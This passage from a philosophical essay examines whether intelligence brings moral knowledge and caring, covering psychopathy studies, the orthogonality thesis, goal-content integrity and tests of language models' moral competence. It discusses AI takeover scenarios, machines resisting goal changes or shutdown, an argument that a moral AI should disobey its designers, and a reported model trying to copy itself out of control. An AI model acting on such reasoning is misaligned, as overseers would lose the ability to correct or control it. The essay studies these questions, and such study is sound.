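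In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) used a test that prisoners could not do well on by condemning every act. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, though some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

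The IQ result gives Railton only a little support, because a higher IQ helps with most sorting tasks. Psychologists also dispute the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes disputes over whether the pattern holds in other cultures and for acts unlike the standard playground examples. If ordinary adults don't always show the pattern, failing to show it is weak evidence of a moral defect.

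### Judging dilemmas

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. The men answered yes or no to whether they would do each act.

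All three groups said yes to impersonal harm more often than to personal harm, and they did not differ significantly on either kind. Yet the psychopaths seemed to have flatter emotions. After a stressful task, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths.

The study's title claims more than this. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to say yes in four of the 11 dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others. The dilemmas did not measure caring, so the claim that psychopaths "don't care" rests on their crimes and other evidence about their emotions. These psychopaths are also a poor example of high intelligence without a conscience, because the seven with a recorded IQ averaged about 82.

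Asking people what they would do may also give different results from asking what is right. Tassy and colleagues (2013) report such a difference in the title of their study of French students, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. But Cima and colleagues also asked about choices and found no difference.

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the overall figure may be too high.

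The result also depends on what counts as atypical. Marshall and colleagues treated willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of deficit, so a philosopher who believed in always saving the greater number would appear to have one. Most of the samples consisted of students and members of the public, few of whom would qualify as psychopaths. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) suggests that the results are also mixed because different components of psychopathy push answers to dilemmas in opposite directions, so their effects may cancel out.

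Marshall and colleagues found a clearer difference in a separate analysis of which considerations people say matter to right and wrong. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether an act harms someone (a correlation of −0.26) and somewhat less weight to fairness, purity and authority.

These results suggest that psychopaths know most of what other people condemn, though they may not condemn it themselves. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits are associated with differences both in people's own standards and in their understanding of society's.

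### Brain damage in infancy and in adulthood

Psychopaths' performance on these tests is little evidence that they failed to learn ethics. Early injuries to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, provide better evidence. In 1999 the neuropsychologist Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered such injuries before they were 16 months old. A car had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other's brain. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings turned out well.

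Their general intelligence was in the normal range, but they stole, lied, neglected their own children and showed little remorse. Punishment made hardly any difference. They also could not plan ahead or keep a job.

People who suffer similar damage as adults may also behave irresponsibly, but they can usually still explain what someone ought to do in an imagined situation and why. The two young adults were impaired at this, and reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as young children do. Anderson and colleagues inferred that the early injuries had prevented them from acquiring moral knowledge that patients injured as adults had already learned and kept.

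Damage in adulthood can nevertheless change some judgements. In research from 2007 that Cima and colleagues summarise, adult patients judged most dilemmas normally but approved unusually often of personally harming one person to save several. Many philosophers would give the same answer, so this result hardly shows that the patients had lost their moral knowledge.

Two cases are too few to establish what early damage usually does. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues later studied a larger but still small group of people with early damage and found them more willing than others to approve of selfish acts that broke moral rules.

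Railton could say that the two young adults support his hypothesis, because they were bad at running their own lives as well as at ethics. By general intelligence he means the ability to solve open-ended problems, which IQ tests largely leave out. This definition is reasonable, but it makes his hypothesis harder to test, because if "intelligence" includes keeping friends and commitments, intelligent people will be better behaved partly by definition.

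### An innate moral grammar

Perhaps people learn ethics easily because they are born with much of it. The legal philosopher John Mikhail develops this idea by analogy with Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language without an innate grammar to start from. Mikhail argues that children likewise make finer moral distinctions than anyone teaches them.

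On his account, the mind first converts an event into a structure by working out who did what, what they were trying to achieve, and which effects were means to that aim and which were side effects. It then applies rules much like those of criminal law, such as a ban on deliberately using force against someone who has not agreed to it. People do this without being able to state the rules, as they do when they speak grammatically.

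Trolley cases seem to fit. Pushing the man off the footbridge uses his body as a means, whereas the person on the sidetrack dies as a side effect. Railton put five cases to his students over several years, and also asked how they would feel about a roommate who had acted in each way:

| What the agent does to save five people | Is the victim a means? | Students who approve | Usual effect on trust |
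|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the trolley to a sidetrack, where it kills one worker | No | About 80% | None |
| Switches it to a loop leading back to the five, where a large worker's body stops it | Yes | About 80% | None |
| Pushes a large man off a footbridge | Yes | About 25% | Lower |
| Beckons to a large man, who steps in front of the trolley | Yes | 30–40% | Lower |
| Waves the five off the track, but another man also responds and steps on to it | No | 70–90% | None |

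Whether the victim is used as a means correctly predicts the majority's answer in every case except the loop, where the order in which people hear the cases may affect their answers. Railton thinks that people imagine what kind of person would do such a thing, using a general understanding of people that they have learned from experience, and this explanation also covers the loop. Students' trust does not depend only on whether they think the act is wrong. About a quarter thought one should push the man, but only about 5 percent would trust the roommate more for doing it. These were informal classroom polls, and Railton treats them as only suggestive.

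If Mikhail is right, a learner with only a child's experience would be at a disadvantage without an innate moral grammar. It might learn from a hundred examples that hurting people is bad and still miss the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. But a machine need not be limited to a child's experience. Language models learned English grammar from vast amounts of text without the kind of innate grammar Chomsky proposed, and a machine might learn a moral grammar the same way.

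Such a machine would have learned how people make moral judgments. If moral truth is independent of human attitudes, an innate moral grammar could be as misleading as Street thinks evolved attitudes are, and a mind without one might even judge some moral questions more accurately.

### Whether feeling is necessary

Feelings might be necessary for learning right from wrong, for acting on that knowledge, or for neither. On Blair's view, a child who hurts someone sees the victim's distress, feels distressed herself, and so learns not to hurt people. A child without this response would lack an important source of moral feedback. The two cases of early brain damage fit this view, although such damage may impair learning from any bad outcome, not just from other people's pain.

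Psychopaths may have learned their fairly normal moral judgements from other people rather than through feeling, so those judgements are weaker evidence against the need for feeling than they seem. A colour-blind man knows that ripe tomatoes are red because other people have told him, and a man who feels nothing at the sight of a victim can learn in the same way that hurting people is wrong. Brain imaging is consistent with this. Cima and colleagues report that psychopaths outside prison made the same judgements as other people, but with less activity in the amygdala, which helps to process fear, and more in an area involved in deliberate reasoning.

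Learning moral judgements second-hand may not work for every question. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling for the victim. When they asked separately about causing emotional distress, psychopathy did affect people's judgements. A learner without feelings may therefore pick up most of what others condemn, as long as it can learn from others who have feelings.

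Being moved by ethics is a different matter. Railton points out that companies and governments make agreements and hold themselves to rules without having emotions. He thinks a machine could similarly model what others want and give their aims weight for their own sake. He compares this to translating "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?", which a machine could recognize as better than "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling nostalgic.

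The comparison with companies is less convincing than the one with translation, because companies consist of people with feelings, some of whom resign or complain when the company does wrong. The comparison with companies also doesn't explain where a machine's concern for others would come from. In people, some of that concern seems to come from empathy, but in a machine it would have to come from something else.

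Whatever moral learning requires besides intelligence need not be conscious feeling. Psychologists use "affect" for a capacity to combine information and quickly redirect attention, memory and motivation, and a machine might have this capacity without being sentient. Research on psychopaths and people with prefrontal injuries cannot settle whether moral learning requires sentience, because both groups are sentient.

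### How Deutsch might reply

Deutsch would probably attribute these moral failures to bad ideas rather than bad hardware. This is an inference from his views that a person is a running program and that any human mind can in principle learn anything explicable. A psychopath would then be someone who has adopted bad ideas about other people and has not criticised those ideas. He could learn better ones, just as Hall could learn Mandarin, but he might never want to.

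Brain research gives this reply some support. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed imaging studies of a brain area that many researchers had linked to psychopathy and found mostly no relationship. If this review is right, most earlier reviews were too confident. According to Nautilus' *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, at least 45 reviews appeared between 2000 and 2022, and the vast majority described the imaging evidence as supporting the view that psychopathy is a brain disorder.

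Prefrontal injuries are harder for Deutsch to explain. The two young adults had much the same homes as their brothers and sisters, so their upbringing is unlikely to be the main reason they turned out so differently. Deutsch could answer, as he does about people born unable to feel love, that an artificial part could replace the missing one. That would preserve his claim that they could in principle learn ethics. But it would also mean that hardware can make ethics far harder to learn while leaving many other subjects learnable, so he could not assume that an AGI would learn ethics as readily as a child does.

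### From patients to machines

Human disorders are an uncertain guide to what machines will do. Researchers usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist that covers criminal history, callousness and impulsiveness, so people who score highly on it behave badly partly by definition. Many studies also recruit in prisons, which hold only the offenders who were caught. More intelligent psychopaths may avoid prison and run businesses instead, in which case these samples would make psychopathy look more strongly associated with low intelligence than it is.

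People also share traits that a machine may lack. Even the two adults with early injuries had human bodies, caring families and most of a human brain. A machine might have none of these, or it might have some substitute that no human has, such as a record of millions of moral arguments. A machine may therefore easily learn what a person cannot learn after an injury, yet struggle with what nearly every child picks up.

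Two abilities may also fail together in people because they depend on neighbouring tissue, even if neither needs the other. A stroke that affects speech often weakens the right arm, although speech does not depend on the arm. So even if psychopaths plan badly and treat others badly, a machine that plans well may not treat others well. A person who plans well and treats others badly is more informative, because one such case shows that planning well does not require treating others well. Railton's successful Machiavellians are people of this kind, although they learned to plan in communities that more cooperative people had built.

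## Whether knowing what is right brings caring about it

A machine that had learned ethics as thoroughly as physics could still behave badly if its moral knowledge had no effect on its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence at more or less any level "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". This is the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

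The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it became a superintelligence, far better than people at almost every intellectual task, it might turn everything it could reach into paperclips. It would use people too, without any hostility, because their bodies contain useful material. Bostrom thinks a machine with a simple goal, such as making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on an island, would be easier to build than one with human values.

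Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays may be unreasonable, but he could still be a brilliant planner, so he is no exception to the thesis. The words "more or less" allow for real exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal in its memory, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

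Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on an online forum, argues that people wrongly move from this modest claim to a more alarming one and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. The thesis gives designers a reason to check a machine's goals, but it gives no estimate of how often those goals will be bad.

Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could believe every moral truth and have no motive to act on any of them. Bostrom's claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal does not depend on Hume's view. Even if believing an act to be wrong always brings some motive to avoid it, a machine with a strong enough desire for paperclips would still do the act to get them. Another machine might plan superbly but never form the moral belief,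 because it lacked something else that moral insight requires.

### Armstrong's three steps

Stuart Armstrong, who later proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone does not reveal what people want, has defended the thesis at length. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, first narrows it. He leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. For all other goals, he argues in three steps:

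1. Highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist.
2. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence at all, they can build one with almost any goal.
3. The same is true of any superintelligent machine that people could build, directly or with the help of other machines.

Armstrong begins the first step with AIXI, which pursues whatever reward its designers choose. No real computer can run it, so he imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the task of designing a machine that could exist and would pursue the same goal. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible, even though no one could build the agent itself. Anyone who disagrees must think there is some goal that no efficient machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe.

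For human-level machines, he points to the range of goals among humans, who have included saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. A digital copy of any of their brains would presumably have the same goals as the original. To go beyond human goals, he imagines a man with a gun to his head. The man will do whatever task the gunman sets, such as walking dogs or filling in forms, and will use all his intelligence to do it well. A designer could build both roles into one program. A simple part would check whether the number of paperclips was rising and threaten to erase the rest of the program if it was not.

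The weakness of this design is that the threatened part wants to survive, not to make paperclips, so it would look for ways to fool or disable the part that threatens it. Armstrong expects a humanlike part to adopt that goal before long, as some hostages come to side with their captors. This might happen, but a design that relies on it is less certain to work than a copy of a brain.

In the third step, Armstrong argues against people who think that all minds above a certain level of intelligence would arrive at the same goals. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. He connects it to a human-level machine whose goal is to make paperclips, which asks the oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips and takes that option. Together the two machines form a superintelligent paperclip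 maximiser. Anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible has to say that nobody could build the oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. Armstrong also quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

Deutsch could reject the oracle, because he thinks a mind creative enough to answer any question would have its own ideas about which questions to answer. Armstrong does not refute this, and he accepts that, for machines people could build, his argument makes the thesis more likely but does not prove it. He also deliberately avoids the dispute over moral realism, so his argument leaves open whether the oracle might learn something about right and wrong that would change what it was willing to do.

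### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

People who worry that AI could wipe out humanity often argue from two premises, that superintelligent AI is possible and would escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about ethics and to ask whether its own goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which finds means to an end without questioning the end. Müller and Cannon conclude that the premises are about different things and so cannot be combined to support the argument.

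Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily imagine this program working out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but they never imagine it working out that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its thinking is arbitrary.

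Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think about and change its final goals. But to decide whether to change them, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is its present goal.

Suppose a machine that values only paperclips considers adopting morality. It expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only 5 if it adopts morality, because it would then spend most of its time helping people. The machine may know that a decent person would choose morality, and it may be able to explain why. But it has not adopted morality yet, so it compares the options by the number of paperclips and keeps its goal. A more intelligent machine would estimate the two numbers more accurately and make the same choice.

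An agent is more likely to achieve its goal in the future if it still has that goal, so almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes to it. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. It would also protect good goals, so a machine that cared about patients would have a reason to keep caring about them.

Dung gives Müller and Cannon the same reply he gives Railton, that a system might understand morality very well and not care about it. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, but an intelligent system may still be good at moral reasoning. A system that can reconsider a goal may have no motive to change it.

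People do seem to change their final goals, though. Someone may set out to be rich and end up wanting to be useful. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reconsiders. Even a hunger striker still wants to eat. But this makes nearly everything people care about a means to food, air and the like, which is hard to believe of someone who gives up a comfortable life to nurse strangers. Häggström's explanation is better. He thinks people do not know what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out different aims until one suits them.

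If that is right, the example of the 100 paperclips applies only to a machine whose goal is as clearly defined as its arithmetic. A machine with vague or conflicting goals would have no single score for comparing its options, and moral arguments might change what it pursued, as they sometimes do for people.

Dung thinks that current training methods give some reason to expect clear goals that do not depend on intelligence. With reinforcement learning, engineers can train even very sophisticated models to maximise something as trivial as the score in a video game. Dung counts a system's reward as its final goal, but only in the sense that it describes how the system behaves. However, a system can learn to pursue something other than its reward, so its goals may be less clear than the reward. Dung also leaves open whether every reward could produce a machine able to do a wide range of complicated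 tasks in the real world. If only some rewards could, general intelligence would put some limits on the goals a system can have.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and switch goals. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do, not simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal unaffected by moral truth, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

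### When changing a goal pays

Sometimes a machine would achieve more of its present goal by giving that goal up. Häggström imagines that a stronger machine captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. If the paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The paperclip maximiser changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

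The same can happen in the example of the 100 paperclips. Suppose that the machine's makers can read its goal, and may switch it off before it makes anything unless it adopts morality:

| Chance that the makers switch it off if it keeps its goal | Paperclips expected if it keeps its goal | Paperclips expected if it adopts morality | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5 | Keeps its goal |
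| 90% | 10 | 5 | Keeps its goal |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | Has no preference |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | Adopts morality |

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains why a machine's promise to behave well may not be enough. Suppose a machine promises Alice a reward if she treats it nicely. Once she has, it gains nothing by giving her the reward, so it won't. Alice can foresee this, so she treats it badly. If the machine visibly changed its goals so that it cared about keeping its word, Alice could trust it and both would be better off. This works only if the machine cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its goals.

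Miller and colleagues tell a story in which a paperclip maximiser gives equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want, so that they will not turn it off. Later it gives a third of the weight to human flourishing and rewrites its code so that people can check this. Eventually it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but by then it no longer wants to. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives the right change because honesty is good for trade, might do something similar if his customers could read his mind, because he would do better business by making himself care about honesty for its own sake.

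These cases from Miller and colleagues count against only a strong version of the orthogonality thesis and do not refute its usual form. They distinguish the strong version, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, on which each such pair need only be possible in some environment. A machine far more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to change its goals. At the other extreme, many equally powerful machines in fierce competition might all end up with nearly the same goals, the ones that best helped them survive.

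There is no reason to expect the goals a machine would benefit from adopting to be moral. A machine could gain by coming to value revenge, since its enemies would then believe its threats. It would also have a reason to care about people who can inspect its goals and punish it, but not about an unconscious patient or anyone else too weak to do either. None of these changes in its goals would come from learning what is right.

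### From moral truth to moral motive

Häggström sees one way in which moral knowledge could improve a superintelligence directly. It requires the following premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any agent that sincerely judges an act to be right is moved to do it.

Together these claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would be moral. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon, because the paperclip maximiser would learn that killing people is wrong and would be moved to stop.

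Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not save humanity, because nobody knows in advance what the moral truths are. Häggström takes up Bostrom's suggestion that pleasure may turn out to be the only thing that matters. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so such a superintelligence might replace them with something that produced more.

None of the premises is a fringe view. Dung reports that 65.35 percent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Moral internalism drew 41.18 percent, and its rival, externalism, drew 44.80 percent. These figures do not show how many accept both realism and internalism. The share would be about 27 percent if the two views were unrelated, but it could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 percent. Dung warns that realists are more likely than other philosophers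 to be externalists, which suggests a share below 27 percent.

Realists might lean that way because, if wrongness is a fact that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, like the height of a mountain, it seems possible to know about it and not be moved. But if calling an act wrong partly expresses disapproval of it, the motive comes with the judgement. So the views that most easily explain why moral judgement moves people tend to be the ones on which there is no independent moral truth for a machine to discover.

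The argument also needs an especially strong kind of internalism. Many internalists say only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Many also accept that other motives can outweigh the moral one, so a paperclip maximiser might feel slightly reluctant but still carry on making paperclips.

### The amoralist

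Dung assumes strong internalism for the sake of argument, but thinks the route from moral truth to moral behaviour still fails. He asks readers to consider an amoralist, someone who understands morality very well but does not care about it. She might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives her friends good advice, but never feels moved to do what she says people ought to do.

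Externalists cite such people to argue against internalism. Strong internalists usually reply that the professor is not sincerely making a moral judgement when she says "I ought to keep my promise", rather than denying that she could exist. She may be using "ought" only in inverted commas, or she may not have fully grasped the concept.

Strong internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what intelligent agents will do. Similarly, defining a bachelor as an unmarried man does not stop any bachelor from marrying. It only means that he is no longer called a bachelor once he does. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, strong internalism implies that it was not making a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung observes, is not comforting.

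A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task except moral judgement would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it a superintelligence. Someone might object to the name because a superintelligence is, by definition, better than people at every intellectual task, including judging right and wrong. If genuine moral judgement requires the right motive, a machine without that motive does not meet this definition.

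Internalists and externalists can disagree about whether such a machine has moral knowledge and still agree about what it will do. To make it behave better, designers could try to give it the separate desire to do what is right that externalists attribute to people. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false need not change its goal when it finds a proof. Similarly, a machine whose final goal was to do whatever is right could change its behaviour with each moral discovery while keeping that goal. Its designers would have to make sure it aimed at what is right rather than what people call right, but the two would look alike in most of the cases available for training.

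### Whether reason supplies its own motive

Kant thought that reason can set its own aims and move people to pursue them, so people can act morally without first having a suitable desire. A Kantian would say that the paperclip maximiser is clever but not fully rational.

The machine in the example compared its options by counting paperclips. A Kantian can object that an agent truly able to step back from its goals would also ask whether to count paperclips. Wanting paperclips does not settle this, because the agent is asking whether to act on that want. It needs a reason, and whatever is a reason for one agent must be a reason for any other agent in the same position. This rules out borrowing money on a false promise, for example, because nobody would lend if everybody did so.

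A Kantian can also say that an agent who sees this needs no further desire to be good. Someone who finds a contradiction in his beliefs already has a reason to change them, and does not first need a desire to be consistent. If reason can change beliefs without the help of a desire, it is not obvious why it could not change aims too. This is the most serious objection to Häggström's reply, because it challenges his assumption that an agent can judge its goals only by the goals it already has.

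One answer to the comparison with beliefs is that a paperclip maximiser's goal gives it a motive to be consistent, because it will make more paperclips if it corrects its false beliefs. It has no such motive to give up the goal itself.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that an agent who rejects morality contradicts itself, whatever its goals are. Armstrong mentions Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) as the basis for one argument that intelligent machines would have to be moral. In outline, Gewirth reasons like this:

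1. An agent that acts for a purpose regards the purpose as worth achieving.
2. It cannot achieve its purposes without freedom and some well-being, so it must regard these as necessary goods.
3. So it must claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them away.
4. Its only ground for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents with purposes have the same ground, so it must grant them the same right or contradict itself.

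According to Gewirth's argument, a paperclip maximiser would have to claim a right not to be switched off, because it cannot make paperclips when it is off. It would then have to admit that people have a right not to be turned into paperclips.

The third step is the doubtful one. The machine can want not to be switched off, and take precautions against it, without thinking that anyone owes it anything. Treating reasons as general also doesn't force it to help others. Two chess players can each accept that the other has an equally good reason to try to win, without either gaining a reason to lose.

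Bostrom could accept Kant's and Gewirth's conclusion and still keep his thesis. He deliberately states it in terms of intelligence, not rationality, because many philosophers take rationality to involve more than intelligence. A machine might predict and plan better than anyone yet lack the part of reason that questions final goals. To rule this out, a Kantian would have to show that nothing could plan so well without that part. Deutsch makes much the same claim about creative minds, and there is little evidence for either view.

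Kant also thought that people can know their duty and fail to do it. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, makes this point about artificial agents. A free agent can recognise an obligation and ignore it, though it cannot break a physical law, and this is why people blame agents who do wrong. She nevertheless argues that if moral realism is true, a genuine moral agent would follow objective morality whatever its designers wanted. She compares ethics with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem all reach the same result. On her view, if designers gave such an agent a mistaken list of values, it would have a duty to disobey them.

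These claims are hard to combine. If a free agent can ignore its obligations, having a duty to disobey bad instructions does not mean that it will disobey them. The conclusion follows only if a "genuine moral agent" is by definition one that does its duty. Sekatskaya's own conditions for being an agent are much weaker. The condition on responding to reasons requires only that, in at least one possible situation, the agent could recognise a good reason to act differently and act on it. A doctor who poisons a patient for an inheritance meets this condition if he would have stopped had a nurse walked in.

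If she is right about such agents, however, their makers could not count on them to obey. A machine that had discovered the moral truth in 1700 would have refused to help run a slave plantation. Its owners would have thought it faulty, and it would have been misaligned in the usual sense of the word.

### Facts and values from the same sentences

Most of these arguments treat a machine's knowledge and its goals as separate. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that they are separate in language models. A language model learns to continue texts that people have written, and people's values affect how those texts continue. After the words "Killing innocent people is", a condemnation is far more likely than a nonsensical description. The model therefore learns facts and values from the same sentences. Further training then favours answers that users find both correct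 and acceptable.

Heylighen imagines asking a language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. He thinks it might suggest better machinery or new materials. He puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero, even if that were technically possible, because almost nothing in its training makes this a plausible next step.

Heylighen also argues that no intelligent agent could be guided by one goal alone, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. In a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60 sequences of moves, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent has to ignore nearly all of its options, and he thinks it needs a rich set of values to judge which ones matter.

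Chess is an awkward example for his argument. Chess engines beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of those sequences, and they choose which to examine by how likely each is to lead to a win. They need some way of ignoring bad moves, but that need not involve concern for others. A paperclip maximiser might likewise learn from experience which plans tend to produce paperclips, and ignore the rest.

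Heylighen is more convincing about language models, although he offers a conceptual argument and no experiment. Models that learn from human writing probably start out closer to human values than a machine with a randomly chosen goal. This makes one kind of bad machine less likely but does not show that it is impossible, so it does not contradict the orthogonality thesis.

Human writing also contains propaganda, fraudsters' letters and murderers' plans in crime novels, and a model that can continue these must know something about how such people think. It also contains its writers' moral mistakes, as the books of 1700 contained mistakes about slavery. Heylighen says that language models have no goals of their own and take them from their users. A system that pursued whatever goal its user gave it would be quite close to what Bostrom describes. Heylighen accepts that some users will have bad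 intentions, and he relies on further training to make models refuse to help them. The danger doesn't come only from users. In an experiment that Sekatskaya describes, a language model tried to copy itself out of its makers' control.

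## What tests of moral competence in language models have found

Large language models are the most general learners built so far. They learned chemistry, tax law, Portuguese and whatever they know about ethics through a single training procedure applied to one enormous body of text. If a general learner picks up ethics as readily as technical subjects, the models' test results should show it.

Deutsch would not accept testing language models as a test of his argument, because he does not count them as universal explainers. But other people make the claim of equal ease about similar systems when they predict that a machine's decency will carry over to hard cases along with its medical skill, and the tests bear directly on that prediction. They can also show whether a model with a very large stock of correct moral verdicts can deal with a case outside that stock, an ability central to Hills's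 account of moral understanding. They cannot show whether a model knows what is wrong or only what people condemn, because the only answer keys come from people.

### What a good answer proves

Most tests measure moral performance, meaning whether a model's answers are acceptable. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues argue for also testing moral competence, which depends on both the answers and the model's reasons for them. If a hospital wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant, a record of good decisions is reassuring only if future patients resemble earlier ones. Competence is the best reason to expect good decisions about kinds of patients nobody anticipated. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained the paper to his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026).

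Haas and colleagues name three problems with testing for moral competence. The first is imitation. Training data includes the standard moral test questions and experts' commentary on them, so a model that gives a sensible answer about a runaway trolley may only be imitating that commentary. Testers therefore need new questions where guessing what the examiner wants to hear does not help. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships.

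A model may still understand an answer it has already read, just as a trainee doctor may understand consent after learning about it from textbooks. But a test reveals little about understanding if the model or person taking it has already read the answers.

The second problem is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and which ones matter depends on the context. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but it is fine when it keeps his surprise party secret, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A tester has to vary both relevant and irrelevant details and see whether only the relevant ones change the model's verdict.

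The third is moral pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, so testers cannot agree on one answer key. Haas and colleagues suggest that writing tests for particular cultures may take an international effort.

May does not believe that present systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

### Advice that people prefer

The best-known favourable result on the models' performance comes from *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues. It asked people to judge the quality of the reasoning, whereas earlier researchers had often asked people to guess which of two moral judgements came from a machine. According to May, many ordinary people prefer an AI system's ethical reasoning to that of other people, and even to that of The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times.

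The word "perceived" in the title is important. Patients often judge a doctor by her manner because they cannot check her diagnosis, and readers of moral advice may likewise favor answers that are fluent and considerate. Companies also train language models to give answers that people rate highly, so we should expect successful training to produce high ratings whether or not the model is responding to the right considerations. The study is good evidence that a machine can learn from text to give moral advice that people find at least as good as an expert's, but weak evidence about why the machine gives that advice.

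By the time someone writes to an advice column, she has also noticed that something in her life raises a moral question and picked out the facts that seem to matter.

### Cases that do not announce what matters

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethics of language models. Nearly all of them used short cases that already stated the morally important facts. The one clear exception had the model follow a raw stream of information and extract what mattered, as most real situations require.

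Of the papers in the survey, 52 compared models' verdicts with some reference standard, such as the opinions of online workers, but only 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information. Twenty-seven assessed the quality of the models' reasons, but none investigated whether those reasons produced the verdicts. This is the most serious gap for competence in Haas and colleagues' sense, because a model could reach its verdict in one way and then write a respectable justification for it.

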